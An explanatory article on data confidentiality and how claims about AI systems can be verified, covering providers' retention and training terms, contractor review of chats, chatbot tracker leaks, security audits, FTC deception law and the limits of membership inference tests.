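# Data confidentiality and the verification of claims about AI systems

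## What is confidential in an AI system, and why that hinders checking

Data confidentiality in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who may see the information used to build and run an AI system, and what they may do with it. Most people use AI through a chatbot or a feature of their office software, which sends their questions and files to computers controlled by a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Users cannot see what the developer does with this data afterwards, so developers make claims about it in privacy policies, contracts and published reports, along with claims about how safe their systems are and what people use them for. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it.

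That evidence is mostly in records that someone has good reason to keep confidential. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a general conflict between verification, which needs access to data, and the owner's rights, which require the data to stay confidential. For example, a developer that opened its chat logs to prove that it protects them would expose the data it is supposed to protect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) starts from the point that the check itself may expose sensitive data, so even a developer that has prevented every ordinary leak faces this problem.

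### Claims and verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020), a study of how AI developers might support their claims, begins with the question of whether a user can verify what a developer claims about the privacy of a new system for translating sensitive documents. Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true.

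If the translation company writes "your documents are safe with us", it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict it. If the company writes instead that it deletes every document within 24 hours of returning the translation, a single document found on its servers on the third day would refute the claim. Brundage and colleagues (2020) list sample claims that differ in the same way, from promising to follow data usage protocols that the developer has specified to promising to act broadly in society's interests. They complain that developers' claims are often too vague to assess with the little information that is public.

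They also borrow a scheme called Claims, Arguments and Evidence from the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. The claim is the assertion, and the evidence is whatever supports it, such as an inspector's search of the translation company's servers. The argument, which is easy to overlook, connects the two. Here it would have to show that documents could not be anywhere other than the servers the inspector searched.

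Verification in this sense is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof, and it comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company supplies. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the upper two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A claim can therefore be worded in a way that makes it verifiable, even though nobody outside the company has the access needed to verify it.

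### Four bodies of confidential material

User data is what people and organisations put into an AI system, what it returns, and the records kept of both. Users, business customers and developers all have reasons to keep it confidential. People tell chatbots private things, which they expect to stay private and which privacy law protects. Business customers rely on contracts, and some of them fear the developer itself. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns of "replacement through knowledge acquisition", in which an AI company learns a customer's trade from its prompts and files and then competes with it. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), notes that competitors could use leaked outputs to recreate a developer's product cheaply, and that a company may also hesitate to reveal that people use its product for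 unsavoury purposes. Of these two reasons, only the risk of copying justifies protecting the data as a trade secret.

Promises about storing, reading or training on what users type depend on this material. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train models on their users' chats. The policies alone cannot confirm this, since they are the companies' own accounts of their conduct. According to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them.

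Training data is the text, images and code from which a developer sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. User data becomes training data when a developer uses it to adjust the weights, not when it only stores or reads it. Developers guard their training sets as commercial secrets. The people whose personal details appear in them, many of whom have never used the product, have a separate privacy interest in keeping them closed. A developer that says it excluded a customer's files, filtered out medical records or used only licensed material is making a claim about its training set. The law gives outsiders limited help. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes existing privacy frameworks, including the European Union's data protection regulation, as incompatible with how developers build foundation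 models, and concludes that the public depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily.

The developer is the main party that wants the weights and code kept secret, partly for commercial reasons, since a competitor who copied the weights would have the product. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add that once a developer releases a model openly, it has no technical means of stopping dangerous uses. Some developers also withhold documents detailing how they think an attacker might use a model to make weapons, because the details would help the attacker. But the code contains the deletion routine and the misuse filter, so a claim that either one works depends on the code. So does the claim that the model answering customers today is the one that auditors examined last spring. Bluemke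 and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the edit problem, meaning that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way of knowing.

Evaluators, the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour, also keep their test questions secret from the developer. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures recall. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming for this reason. Published safety scores depend on this secrecy, which is awkward to maintain because the questions have to reach the model. If the evaluator sends them through the ordinary service, they arrive on the developer's servers as user data. The public cannot inspect the questions either, so readers of the score have to trust that they were good.

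One machine often holds two or more of these secrets. A developer that runs its model on a cloud company's computers wants to hide the weights from that company, and the user wants to hide the prompts from the developer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) attributes the spread of hardware-protected computing in AI to the need to hide both at once.

These reasons for secrecy are mostly sound, but they are also convenient for developers. Brundage and colleagues (2020) accept that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and the misuse of their systems, but say the problem is that these concerns create an incentive to evade scrutiny. An outsider can't tell whether a developer is refusing access in good faith or to hide something.

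### User data as subject and as evidence

User data can be the subject of a claim about an AI system or the evidence for one. The claim "we do not train on your files" is about what happened to particular records, and the evidence for it lies in training sets, deletion logs and the behaviour of the finished model. To check the claim "misuse of our system is rare", a person or a program has to go through users' conversations and count cases of misuse. Nearly all of those conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong and never offered their chats as evidence.

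Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on how people use their products, but outsiders can seldom test claims that use conversations as evidence. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel and colleagues responded by assembling 24,521 conversations whose users had consented to their collection. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only aggregated categories and percentages. Asking for consent produced a much smaller collection, but one that researchers can read. The groups in Anthropic's pilot could not read the conversations, and Anthropic concedes that this makes misleading categories hard to catch.

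Some organizations are more hopeful. CDT considers the obstacles to sharing usage data "navigable", and the Partnership on AI, a coalition that tracks developers' practices, holds that providers hosting their own services can follow how people use their models without compromising privacy. Providers may well be able to learn this, but that leaves open how anyone else could confirm what they report.

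The two roles can also conflict. Some business customers buy zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to store their inputs and outputs after processing them, usually with exceptions. A provider that keeps this promise deletes the records that it or anyone else would need to establish later how much misuse there was. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to support zero data retention while still letting the company monitor for risky activity (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). A customer then has two claims to check, that the provider does not retain data and that it monitors for risky activity, and evidence kept for one can count against the other.

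### Structured transparency

If disclosing the records is unacceptable but withholding them leaves the claim untested, the remaining option is to reveal only the answer to one question. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this aim structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets the public learn the count without revealing how anyone voted.

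Three problems make it hard to share confidential information for checking. Once information is shared, no technical barrier stops the recipient from reusing it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. The bundling problem is that a fact is often credible only alongside other facts. A driver's licence shown at a bar to prove age also reveals the holder's address, but a date of birth cut out of the card would convince no one. Appointing a trusted overseer to look at everything on the public's behalf eases both problems but creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows more than anyone else and somebody must oversee them.

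Trask and colleagues divide the task into input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. A hospital might send patient notes to an AI provider for summarising, under a contract that forbids the provider from keeping them. If the hospital asks a year later whether the provider still has any of the notes in storage, some person or program has to compare the notes with the stored records.

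Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it. The provider's storage holds other customers' records, which the hospital must not read. But if the hospital hands over its notes so that the provider can search for them, it gives the provider a new copy of what the provider was supposed to have deleted. The comparison therefore has to run where neither side can see the other's data, for instance in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read.

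Output privacy means that whoever receives the answer cannot infer the inputs from it. An answer of "no match" reveals little. But a hospital free to search for any text could enter a guess about a stranger's illness, and a match would reveal that some other clinic had sent it. The system should therefore accept only notes that the hospital can show it sent. Trask and colleagues' main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a result, usually achieved by adding random noise. It suits statistics about large groups but not this hospital's search, because noise that hides any single record would also hide a single note that the provider had kept.

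Input verification is assurance that information comes from the right source. The hospital needs to know that the search covered the provider's real storage and not a copy that had been cleaned up first. Cryptographic signatures could show which system the records came from and on what date, but they could not rule out a second copy on a backup or in a folder where an engineer was tracing a fault. This gap is probably the weakest point of the check.

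Output verification is assurance about the processing itself. A program that always printed "no match" would satisfy both kinds of privacy, so the hospital also needs evidence that the agreed search ran to completion. An auditor could watch the search, or the provider could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data.

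Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Without it, the provider could later switch to a less strict search, or the hospital could widen its own search to patients who are not its own. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. The hospital, the provider and a regulator might each hold one key.

Trask and colleagues argue that such tools make the trade-off between privacy and verification less severe than it seems, though they grant that the copy problem can never be fully solved and that computing on encrypted data is slow. They also warn that the tools can be used for good or bad purposes. In the hospital's case, for example, a provider could pass all five parts honestly after training a model on the notes and then deleting them. The statement that no note remains in storage would be true, but details about patients might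 survive in the model's weights. The hospital also needed to ask whether the notes had been used for training.

The hospital first has to establish what the claim covers, including which data, which acts, what period and what exceptions. It can then run tests that need no one's permission, such as probing the model from outside for traces of the notes. These tests take little effort and can refute a promise, though they seldom confirm one. If the claim survives, the hospital has to get access to the confidential evidence by contract, through sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof, or with the help of a court or regulator. It must then judge which parts of the claim the evidence covers and which still rest on the provider's word.

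## Turning a promise about user data into statements that can be checked

When a hospital asks an AI provider how it will treat patient notes, the provider often first answers with something like "your data is private". Nobody can check that claim as it stands. It combines at least six statements, about what the provider collects, how long it keeps the data, whether it trains models on it, who reads it, which other companies receive it, and what remains after the user deletes it. A provider can keep some of these promises while breaking others, and outsiders can get evidence on only a few.

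### Six statements and the evidence for each

Outsiders can check part of what a provider collects, because that data leaves from a browser or phone that the user controls, where ordinary software can record it. They cannot see the records that a provider creates on its own servers, such as safety scores or summaries of past chats. European law entitles people to ask for a copy of their personal data, which may reveal some of these records, but they rely on the provider to compile it.

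The evidence of how long a provider keeps data is in its storage systems, backups and deletion logs, which outsiders normally can't access. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and is deleted from back-end storage within 30 days. An empty chat history can therefore mislead users, because the back-end copy may still exist.

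To check whether a developer trained on user data, outsiders can test the finished model for traces of particular texts, but they cannot inspect the training sets. Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who led the comparison of six developers' privacy policies, complains in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know what companies remove from chats before training on them.

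To learn which staff and contractors read user data, an outsider would need the logs of who opened which conversation, or the provider's contracts with outsourcing firms. Providers publish neither, so leaks have been an important source of this information.

Companies other than the provider can receive user data from the user's device or from the provider's servers. Users can monitor what their device sends, but for transfers between servers they depend on the supplier lists that providers publish for business customers. These lists include the companies' names but not what data each one received.

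Deleting a chat does not undo earlier uses of it, such as training, and a company that received the chat still has its copy. Even the provider may be unable to show what happened to copies it shared.

The hospital can ask the provider to state the scope of each promise. "We delete your data" might become "we delete this account's prompts and outputs from live storage and backups within 30 days, except those that our safety filter flags". If the provider will not sign the longer sentence, the hospital should ask which part is untrue.

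### The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The published terms differ more between types of account than between companies. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company trains ChatGPT on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. For business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model), OpenAI trains on inputs and outputs only if the organisation chooses to share them. Anthropic and Google make a similar distinction between consumers and businesses.

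| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user allows it, and then keeps them for up to five years | Trains on Gemini chats unless the user changes the settings; can keep reviewed chats for up to three years |
| Business | Does not train unless the organisation opts in | Does not train by default; deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions | 2025 terms: does not train without permission; logs some prompts for a limited time to detect abuse |
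| Zero data retention | 2025 terms: needs OpenAI's approval; excludes functions that have to store data | Needs a separate agreement; 2025 terms: Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters | 2025 terms: customer must switch off temporary caching and obtain an exemption from abuse logging |

A zero data retention arrangement can still allow some data to be kept. Under Google's 2025 terms, a business that let the model use Google Search could not stop Google from storing the related prompts and answers for 30 days. According to OpenAI's developer documentation from the same year, the company kept images that its filter flagged as possible child abuse material so that a person could review them. A hospital buying such an arrangement needs a list of the functions it covers, because an employee who turns on web search may send patient notes through a function that isn't covered.

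Ordinary accounts have broader exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the 30-day limit for API data but lets the company keep data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to keep flagged consumer prompts for up to two years, the scores from its safety filters for seven, and data that users submitted with feedback or bug reports for ten.

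Legal holds, which require a company to keep possible evidence for a lawsuit, can override any of these periods. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI warned in one version of its help page that recent legal developments might affect how long it kept data from certain services.

These exceptions weaken the test that made a deletion promise verifiable. If the hospital finds one of its notes on the provider's servers on day 40, the provider can reply that a filter flagged it, and the hospital may have no record to check that claim against. The hospital would do better to ask in advance for a count of its records held under each exception and a notice whenever the provider adds a record.

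The defaults also change. Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. That year Anthropic (2025) asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether to allow training, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that users resumed. The change was at least easy to notice, since users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

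Changes to a privacy policy are easier to miss. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded two changes to OpenAI's policy in spring 2026. In April the company removed a passage on how it shares personal data with marketing partners through cookies, and in May it added one allowing it to share limited information with selected marketing partners. These are a third party's summaries, so anyone relying on them should compare the policies themselves. A customer who wants to hold a provider to its promises should save a dated copy of the terms when signing.

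### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

Users can learn little from the default training setting about whether people will read their chats. Drawing on leaked internal documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them, for instance by making the chatbot flatter users less. Some see whole conversations, including sensitive personal details. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing what they write.

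OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It uses a program called Privacy Filter to do this. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that the program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The reviewers do not see usernames, but above a prompt they can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes includes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A writer may still be recognisable after de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, and a summary of this kind makes recognition easier.

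Other developers, including Google, also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who have switched on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. A year earlier, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but that contractors working on personalisation may see some.

Two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors receive real prompts and that its filtering is imperfect. The figure of hundreds of contractors comes from Cox's reporting. The figure of millions, the lack of consent and the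 deception are allegations that no court had tested when the plaintiffs filed.

In an earlier, separate case, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California in August 2026 to dismiss a suit by a user who claims that it passed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that she had consented to terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". A court could accept that argument without deciding what Meta and Google received.

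Disclosure is also in dispute in the contractor affair. When 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. It pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected the conversations, citing a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held, in a case about another organisation, that the duty to inform does not depend on whether the recipient of the data can identify anyone. If Constantin's reading is right, removing usernames would not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the reviewers.

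Settling the remaining factual questions would require the code that selects conversations for review and a list of the conversations it selected. Together, the code and list would show, for example, whether OpenAI honours users' training settings when it chooses conversations for its reviewers.

### Watching what chatbots send to trackers

Researchers were able to learn without a leak which companies receive data directly from users' devices. Many websites and apps contain trackers, pieces of code from firms such as Google or Meta that measure visits or help target advertising. The code runs on the user's device and sends reports from there. Encryption hides the reports from others on the network, but the user's browser can display their contents.

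Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, used this access to study nine AI assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Le Chat and Meta AI. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, the researchers ran every test in Spain in May 2026, using Chrome's developer tools for the websites and a specially prepared phone for the eight services with Android apps. They posed as a user with a medical condition and recorded the traffic while varying the account type, the response to the cookie banner and whether they shared the conversation.

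All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking service, and the team traced the traffic to 44 organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation data, such as a link, title, prompt or screenshot. They often sent an identifier with it, such as a hashed email address. Hashing scrambles the address, but the same method always produces the same result for the same address, so companies can use that result to match a person across services. Rejecting non-essential cookies helped only a little, as 80.8% of the third-party services remained active.

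The danger of a link to a chat depends on whether a stranger who has it can open the chat, and for most services the link was probably harmless. ndurner's *LeakyLM* raises this objection to a preliminary report on four services, which IMDEA Networks announced in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026). Of the four, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity produced links that could have given a tracker access to the conversation, so the report's framing was more alarming than its evidence for ChatGPT and Claude justified.

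The later study found disclosures that occur without anyone opening a link. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* reports that Grok, Gemini and Le Chat passed on chat titles. The AI writes these titles from the user's first question, and they can reveal an illness or a debt. Perplexity's Android app sent what users typed to Wingify, a testing service. When a user shared a Grok conversation, the page sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok. The researchers stress that they have no evidence that the recipients read any of this.

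The study has some weaknesses. The team analysed each configuration only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results. Services may also behave differently in other countries. The team counted advertising and analytics addresses belonging to Google, Microsoft and Meta as third parties even when the assistant belonged to the same company. That is defensible for a study of tracking, but checking whether Gemini sends data outside Google requires a count that excludes Google's own addresses.

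Other researchers have found similar leaks. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that 15 of 20 chatbots shared links or conversation identifiers with third parties. In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 13 of 25 general-purpose chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and Google and Meta were the main recipients. The proportions are not comparable because the samples and definitions differ, but separate measurements like these are much stronger evidence than any provider's description of its own data sharing.

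Even so, they can refute the statement "we share your conversations with nobody" more easily than confirm it. A provider can send data to an advertiser from its own servers, and that traffic never passes through the user's device. The IMDEA researchers found settings in Claude's web client that indicated this kind of forwarding to eleven advertising and analytics services for users who had accepted non-essential cookies. They could read the settings but not observe the transfers. Network traffic also doesn't show how long a provider keeps a chat, who reads it, or whether it enters a training set.

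### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates attest

Providers usually point business customers to security audits as evidence of what happens on their servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. These are better evidence than a privacy policy because outside auditors have examined the company, but the audits are narrower than many customers assume.

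The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2. The provider describes its system and its controls, such as the procedures that determine which employees can open a customer's files. An independent accounting firm then gives an opinion. In a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, often by checking samples of records. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can choose to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

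A provider could therefore obtain a clean SOC 2 report and still train on its customers' files, if doing so broke no commitment the report covers. To find out what the report covers, the hospital has to read the full version, which providers normally release only under a confidentiality agreement. It should check whether the report covers the product it is buying and the period it cares about, whether the auditors found controls that failed, and whether any suppliers were left out. AI providers often rent computers from cloud companies, and the auditors may exclude those companies' controls, in which case the hospital also needs the cloud company's report.

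ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation must assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and review how well they work, and an outside body checks that it does. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The organisation decides which of its products and offices the certificate covers, and it may leave out controls in the standard's reference list if it justifies the omission. The certificate shows that the organisation manages security systematically, but it gives no direct evidence about what happened to a particular patient's notes.

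Of the six statements, these audits help most in checking who can read the data and whether deletion routines run. They help least with training use and deliberate sharing, where the worry is that the company's own policy permits what the customer thinks the company has ruled out.

### When a privacy promise is false

In the United States, a false privacy promise can be illegal even where no privacy statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, so a provider that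 advertises privacy may still be deceptive if it describes the exceptions deep in its terms. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that they could be liable for breaking promises not to train on customers' data, wherever they had made those promises.

Two earlier cases resemble the disputes over chatbots. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that it kept them indefinitely, and in a 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos and face recognition models it had developed using users' pictures. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, promised to keep users' health data private but, according to the FTC, sent it to analytics services belonging to Facebook, Google and others. The Wall Street Journal exposed the transfers in 2019 by testing what the app sent, much as the IMDEA team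 did with chatbots.

Deception law gives providers a reason to avoid false statements, but also to make vague ones, because the FTC has to identify a claim that was likely to mislead. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, though it can seek large penalties if the company later violates an order. Individuals cannot sue under the Act. Everalbum and Flo Health both settled without admitting the allegations, so neither case produced a court finding on whether the company had broken its promise.

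## Testing whether particular data was used to train a model

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings, and he had used Claude heavily in the work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, says that he kept analyses of these systems and drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel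 keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude also had access to some of the team's files on Google Drive and its Slack messages.

Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately copied his work, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggests. But he also told the New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes this remark and Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

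The overlap between the two findings proves little. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Claude could have found the pattern in public DNA data without Mestre's files.

Anthropic's denial is also hard to interpret. Since 2025 its consumer terms have allowed it to train on the chats of users who agree, so the statement that Claude was not trained on any transcripts may refer only to the model that ran the search. Anyone checking the statement would need to know which version of Claude ran the search and whether Mestre had agreed to training. The claim about access matters too, because Anthropic says a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory's experiments.

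Four sets of records would mostly settle the matter. A complete list of the data used to train that version of Claude, including anything derived from chats, would show whether Mestre's work was included. Access logs would show whether any employee had opened his conversations. The instructions and working records of the 950 agents would show how much direction the agents received. Mestre's dated drafts and chats would show how closely his findings matched Claude's.

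Neither side can simply publish what it holds. Anthropic's training data is a commercial secret and contains other people's personal information. Its access logs concern its employees and other users, and the agents' records may include discoveries that Anthropic has not yet followed up. Mestre would have to reveal the unpublished research he was trying to protect, some of which belongs to his colleagues. His files could also show only what he gave Claude, not what Anthropic did with it. Without Anthropic's records, an outsider can test only the model.

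### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues gave an early demonstration on models that sort records into categories. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differed between records it had trained on and records it had not. The test worked on some models from Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records.

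With a language model, the tester begins by scoring the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. Training on a text adjusts the weights so that the tokens in that text become more probable. To test one of Mestre's drafts, the tester would run it through the model, record the probability of each token that actually comes next, and average the logarithms of these probabilities:

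score = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2) + … + log *p*(token *n*)]

A high score means that the model predicted the text well. But a model will also predict formulaic text well without having been trained on it, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the text was in the training data.

To test whether a developer trained a model on a disputed text, a tester can score how well the model predicts that text. The tester then compares this score with the model's scores on similar texts that the developer certainly did not use. A better comparison also uses a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the disputed text. Subtracting the reference model's score on the disputed text from the tested model's score removes much of the effect of the text being easy to predict.

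Finally, the tester sets a threshold and counts any text that scores above it as a hit. If 10 of 1,000 unused texts score above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%. The true-positive rate is the proportion of used texts that score above it. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text that wasn't used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is more informative when the test is used to accuse a developer, because a test with a fairly good AUC can still identify hardly any training texts with confidence.

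### Results on large language models

Membership inference has mostly performed poorly on large language models, which could mean that the tests were weak or that the models retain little trace of individual texts. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights each. Their test compares a text's score under the target model with its scores under reference models that were trained on it and others that were not.

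Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for target models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. For the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating the data made the test more accurate. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. No outsider could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these figures are probably better than an accuser could achieve.

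Tests that need fewer resources can also look better than they are. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They matched used and unused texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the simplest, adjusts a text's score for how much a compression program can shrink it. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the used and unused texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. A test can therefore appear to detect training when it is only detecting differences in wording or age between two groups of texts.

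Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and how well the model already predicted them, and randomly chose one document from each pair to train on. Then they repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's official training with the chosen documents inserted. Their reference model, from the Allen Institute's own run, was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, which makes it a better reference than any real accuser would have.

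For 4,832 pairs of documents, the researchers checked that neither was already in the training data and inserted one of them once. The inserted document's score rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of these pairs, so a single exposure leaves a trace. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%, and tests without a reference model detected at most 1.6%.

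Detection rates varied widely by type of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, the basic test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Mestre's dissertation is more like the papers. If Anthropic had trained once on one draft, even an excellent test would probably have missed it.

Documents that are repeated in the training data are easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. The copies were identical, whereas successive drafts of a dissertation differ, so eight drafts might be harder to detect than eight copies.

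Much of the trace that a document leaves in a model fades as training continues. Documents that the researchers inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted late. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot reduced the effect less, leaving 89% of the average.

An organisation with many files has a better chance of detecting training on its data than one with a single document. In this experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to give the test an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at the 5% significance level. The test needed 87 pairs with a poorer reference model, the published version of OLMo 2 from before the final stage. A hospital with thousands of patient notes could supply that many, but it would also need comparable notes that the provider had certainly not used.

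Suitable comparison notes are hard to find. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar papers. This indirect effect was larger than the additional effect of inserting a paper (0.0421 against 0.0232 on their scale). If the hospital compared its notes with ordinary web pages, it could therefore mistake training on another hospital's notes for training on its own. Collecting more notes would not correct this error.

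### What a hit proves

Suppose that an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer trained on a particular document. The test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, similar to the results above for a single exposure. In 1,000 such cases, the investigator should expect these results:

| | Hit | Miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer used the document | 5 | 95 | 100 |
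| Developer did not use it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

Of the 14 hits, only 5 are correct, so a hit raises the probability of training use from 10% to about 36%. Even after this large increase, it is more likely than not that the developer did not use the data. Of the 986 misses, 95 are wrong, so a miss lowers the probability only to about 9.6%, which is too small a change to clear a developer.

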